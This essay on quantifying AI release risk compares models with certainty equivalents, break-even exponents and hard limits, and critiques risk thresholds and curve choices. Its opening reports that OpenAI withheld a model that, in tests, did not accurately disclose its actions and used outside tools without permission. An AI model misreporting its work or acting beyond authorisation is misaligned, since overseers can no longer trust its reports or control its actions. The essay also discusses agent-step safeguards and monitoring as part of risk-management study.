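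On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could also use outside tools without asking, even when that might be unsafe.

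The same model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, a fault that OpenAI calls laziness. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between the two and said the bar is extremely high for models shipped to users. A CE can express this kind of trade-off. A model that gives up too easily causes many small losses, while one that presses on without permission causes fewer but possibly severe ones. The reported remarks don't include failure rates, amounts of harm, or the number of unfinished tasks OpenAI would accept to prevent one unauthorised action. The company may have such figures, but outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

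OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organises the company's precautions by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This list doesn't add up the harm that remains. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers across the industry tend to judge each risk separately, and that their criteria for combining risks are often absent or implicit, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that does well on all the others.

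### From capability thresholds to risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early proposal for limiting risk directly. A risk threshold might require, for instance, that a model add no more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Such a limit is more principled than a capability threshold, because a capability matters only through the harm it leads to. It is also much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable.

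They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They said risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) later moved closer to direct estimates of harm. It proposed sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each category requires. In its example, a risk manager might accept either an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm or a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject the first at 95% and the second at 5%.

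Those four judgements imply a view about how much worse serious harm is than insignificant harm. Suppose they all follow from a single limit on expected disutility. A 1% chance of serious harm is within the limit and a 95% chance of insignificant harm is over it, so serious harm must be less than 95 times as bad. A 5% chance of serious harm is over the limit and an 85% chance of insignificant harm is within it, so serious harm must be more than 17 times as bad. If "serious" meant a death and "insignificant" a wasted hour, hardly anyone would accept a ratio below 95. The numbers are illustrative, but people who draw a real risk matrix make the same kind of judgement, often without stating it.

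*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) suggests that developers model the routes from hazard to harm, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set beforehand. It argues that a capability score is an input to such a model and can't replace its output, which has to be in units of harm and likelihood. Regulators could compare a certainty equivalent with the threshold, but only if they can agree on the curve used to calculate it.

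### Model C and the break-even exponent

They may not need to agree on one. Suppose a developer must choose between model B, which causes harm of 100 in 0.01% of runs, and a new model C, which causes harm of 1 in 2% of runs. (C is model A with its failure rate doubled, as in the earlier comparisons.) C's mean harm is 0.02, twice B's 0.01, but C has no severe failures.

Under power disutility, C's expected disutility is 0.02 × 1^*γ*, which is 0.02 for every exponent. B's is 0.0001 × 100^*γ*. The two are equal when

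100^*γ* = 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200, so *γ* = ln(200) / ln(100) = 1.15.

B is the better model below this break-even exponent, and C is better above it. At 1.15 both models have a CE of about 0.033. More generally, if each model has only one size of failure, the break-even exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of their failure rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their harms. This exponent does not depend on the unit of harm.

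For exponential disutility the condition is

0.0001 × (exp(100*θ*) − 1) = 0.02 × (exp(*θ*) − 1).

Trying values of *θ* soon gives about 0.0127, or a risk tolerance of about 79 units of harm, though no simple formula solves for *θ*. Both curves then treat 200 failures of harm 1 as equally bad as one failure of harm 100. Readers will probably find that ratio the easiest version to use, because they can judge it without knowing about exponents.

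| Reader's view | Failures of harm 1 as bad as one of harm 100 | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.84, from the road-safety survey | 48 | B |
| Plain mean | 100 | B |
| Exponent of 1.24 | about 300 | C |
| Squared harm | 10,000 | C |

An evaluator who published only the CEs for squared harm, 1 for B and 0.14 for C, would not help a reader who prefers the mean. All four readers can use the break-even value. They can also use it to see that they disagree about how many small failures they would accept to prevent a large one. Someone who would accept 150 and someone who would accept 250 hold fairly similar views, but they should choose different models.

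The break-even exponent is only as accurate as the test results used to calculate it. Suppose C's failure rate is known and B's comes from 100 failures in a million runs. A 90% confidence interval for B's rate then puts the exponent between 1.12 and 1.19. If B's rate comes from one failure in 10,000 runs, the exponent's range widens to 0.81–1.80, and the evaluator can't tell which model has the lower mean harm. Errors in grading harm also change the exponent. If B's failures cause harm of 1,000 instead of 100, it falls to 0.77.

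When failures vary in size, two systems can have more than one break-even value. Suppose C also has a one-in-100-million chance per run of causing harm of 10,000, which raises its mean harm only from 0.02 to 0.0201. B is still better below an exponent of about 1.15, and C is better from there to just below 2. Above that, B is better again because C's largest failure outweighs everything else. Evaluators should therefore search the whole range of exponents that readers might choose and report every break-even value.

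### What to fix before the test

The evaluator should first write down what one unit of harm is, how many units each severity level represents, and which population of runs the test will sample. The plan should also fix the unit of aggregation, because squaring the harm of each run favours C, while squaring the total harm of a million independent runs favours B.

The next step is to choose a range of curvature rather than a single value, since the grounds for any particular exponent are weak. If the range runs from 1.2 to 2, C has the lower CE throughout. If it runs from 1 to 1.5, it includes the break-even value, and the evaluator should report that the test doesn't settle the choice. The plan should state what happens then, for example that the developer will choose the model with the lower CE at the top of the range.

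A developer has money at stake, so it matters who sets the range. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and the same argument seems to apply to curvature. They also argue that thresholds can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, so someone other than the developer should probably check the grading too.

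### What to publish afterwards

The most useful thing to publish is the full severity table, with the number of runs at each level of harm. Anyone can then calculate a certainty equivalent using their own curve for how bad each level is.

| Harm | Runs of model B | Runs of model C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 980,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The evaluator uses these counts to calculate CEs across the chosen range, each with an upper bound. Here the bounds use 95% limits on the failure rates and allow for the possibility that C also has failures of harm 100 that the test missed.

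| Exponent *γ* | CE of model B | Upper bound | CE of model C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1.24 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

When disutility is harm squared, more than half of the expected disutility used to calculate C's upper bound comes from severe failures, even though none were observed. An evaluator who left the empty row out of the calculation would miss that contribution.

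These bounds cover only sampling error. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin for other problems, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment, and users who bypass the safeguards. Developers often omit this margin. An evaluator who includes one should state it separately from the curvature, so that readers can see how much of the caution comes from concerns about the evidence and how much from values.

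### Comparing release with the alternative

A low CE is not enough to justify a release, since the developer could also withhold the model. To compare releasing with withholding, the evaluator needs an estimate of the benefits. If one unit of harm is a lost eight-hour working day, then with *γ* at 1.24, C's CE of 0.043 is about 20 minutes and B's CE of 0.059 is about 29 minutes. Taken literally, these figures mean that C would be worth releasing if an average run saved its user more than 20 minutes, and B if it saved more than 29.

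These figures are less reliable than the ranking of the models. An exponential curve with *θ* at 0.019 also treats about 300 small failures as equally bad as one large one, but it gives only 10 minutes for C and 14 for B. The power curve gives higher figures because it puts so little weight on small, certain harms. One way to avoid the problem is to count each failure of harm 100 as 300 failures of harm 1, and each failure of harm 1 as a full day. The total is then 0.02 days per run for C (9.6 minutes) and 0.03 days for B (14.4 minutes). An evaluator who uses a power curve to rank models should therefore be wary of using the same CE to decide whether to release any of them.

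Withholding a model rarely reduces harm to zero, because people keep using something else. In the medical benchmark described earlier, doing nothing risked severe harm more often than any of the models did. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so the relevant comparison was between those two models.

The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If a rule let each new model's CE be up to 10% above its predecessor's, ten releases could raise the CE to about 2.6 times its original value. Publishing the absolute CE next to the comparison would reveal the increase.

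A developer could also choose an option between releasing a model and withholding it, such as adding safeguards or limiting who has access. Each option has its own CE and its own cost. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. The developer could calculate how much such a measure lowers the CE and decide whether the reduction justifies the cost.

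Benefits are hard to measure, though. Caputo and colleagues think that developers should consider them alongside risks, but that fair comparisons need more work on measurement. Ziosi and colleagues go further and call cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty. The people who benefit may also not be the people who are harmed. It is therefore safer to publish the benefit estimate separately than to subtract it from the CE.

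### Choosing the curve after seeing the results

Suppose the developer wants to release model B, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. Setting *γ* to 1.1 gives a CE of 0.023 for B and 0.029 for C, so B looks safer. A developer who preferred C could set *γ* to 1.2, which gives 0.046 for B and 0.038 for C. Both exponents look moderate, and either developer could plausibly defend their choice. A reader who saw only the final CEs could not tell that the exponent had been chosen to favour one model.

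A developer who can still change the exponent, the unit of aggregation and the harm assigned to the top severity level will usually find some combination that favours the preferred model, and each setting left open makes this easier. Fixing all three beforehand prevents this. If the developer fixed none of them, publishing the break-even value limits the damage.

People can also choose a setting for good practical reasons unrelated to how bad severe harm is. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that checks each step an AI agent is about to take. It samples 200 possible outcomes of the step, scores the risk of each and takes a weighted average of the highest scores. If that average exceeds what is left of a fixed risk budget, the safeguard blocks the step and the agent has to try something else.

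The safeguard needs a cut-off for where the tail begins. Pan and colleagues tried six cut-offs, from 0.25 to 0.99, and seven budgets, from 5 to 10,000. Higher cut-offs and smaller budgets improved safety but also blocked more legitimate work. The team settled on a budget of 20 and a cut-off of 0.95, which marks off roughly the worst 5% of outcomes. They called this combination a "practical sweet point" between usefulness and safety.

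This is a reasonable way to tune a filter. Across four models, the average success rate of one type of attack fell from 77% to 45%, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. But a different mix of tasks and attacks could have produced a different cut-off, so 0.95 is not evidence of how much weight severe harm deserves. The budget is also hard to interpret, because it is in units of a risk score that gives a critical action a base value of 12 and a low-risk action 0.5.

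An evaluator who borrowed the cut-off for a release decision would unknowingly be choosing between models B and C. The measure is close to a plain tail average, because its weights rise by only about 5% across the worst 5% of outcomes. Over the worst 5% of runs, B's tail average is 0.2 and C's is 0.4, which makes B look safer. B also scores better at the four lower cut-offs that Pan and colleagues tried, and the two models score the same at 0.99. C scores better only if the tail is narrower than 1%, which they did not test.

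### When a hard limit serves better

A certainty equivalent lets an improvement in one part of the harm distribution offset a deterioration in another. With *γ* at 1.24, the CE would stay the same if model C's rate of small failures fell from 2% to 1% and a new failure of harm 100 appeared in one run in 30,000. Some people will reject that trade-off outright if the large failure is a catastrophe.

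A hard limit sets a maximum probability for harm above a stated level, however the rest of the distribution looks. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

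Suppose an AI regulator allowed harm of 50 or more in at most one run in 100,000. Model B exceeds this limit tenfold and C meets it, so the regulator can judge both without discussing curvature. The limit is also easy to explain to the public. But it doesn't count harm below 50. A model that caused harm of 49 in every run would pass, and the limit doesn't distinguish C from an equally useful model with half as many small failures.

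A limit per run can also allow much more risk than it seems to. If a service handles a billion runs a year and its failures are independent, keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe at about one in 10,000 requires a chance per run of about one in 10 trillion. By the rule of three, no feasible test could confirm a chance that low by counting failures.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks. Engineers can give such guarantees for systems they have designed from first principles, but AI developers mostly can't, because training produces models whose inner workings they don't fully understand. The nearest substitute may be evidence that a model is unable to cause a given catastrophe, which is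 a good reason to keep capability thresholds for the worst outcomes.

A hard limit works better than a CE when people agree that an outcome is unacceptable but can't agree on how bad it is compared with smaller harms. It also works better for harms so large that the CE would depend almost entirely on the figure someone chose for them. A CE is more useful when failures vary widely in size and no single one is intolerable, or when several models meet the limit and the developer has to choose among them. That comparison should still count the severe failures the limit allows, because two models can both meet it with very different chances of disaster. If every option breaks the limit, including leaving an older model in use, the developer has to compare how much harm each would do.
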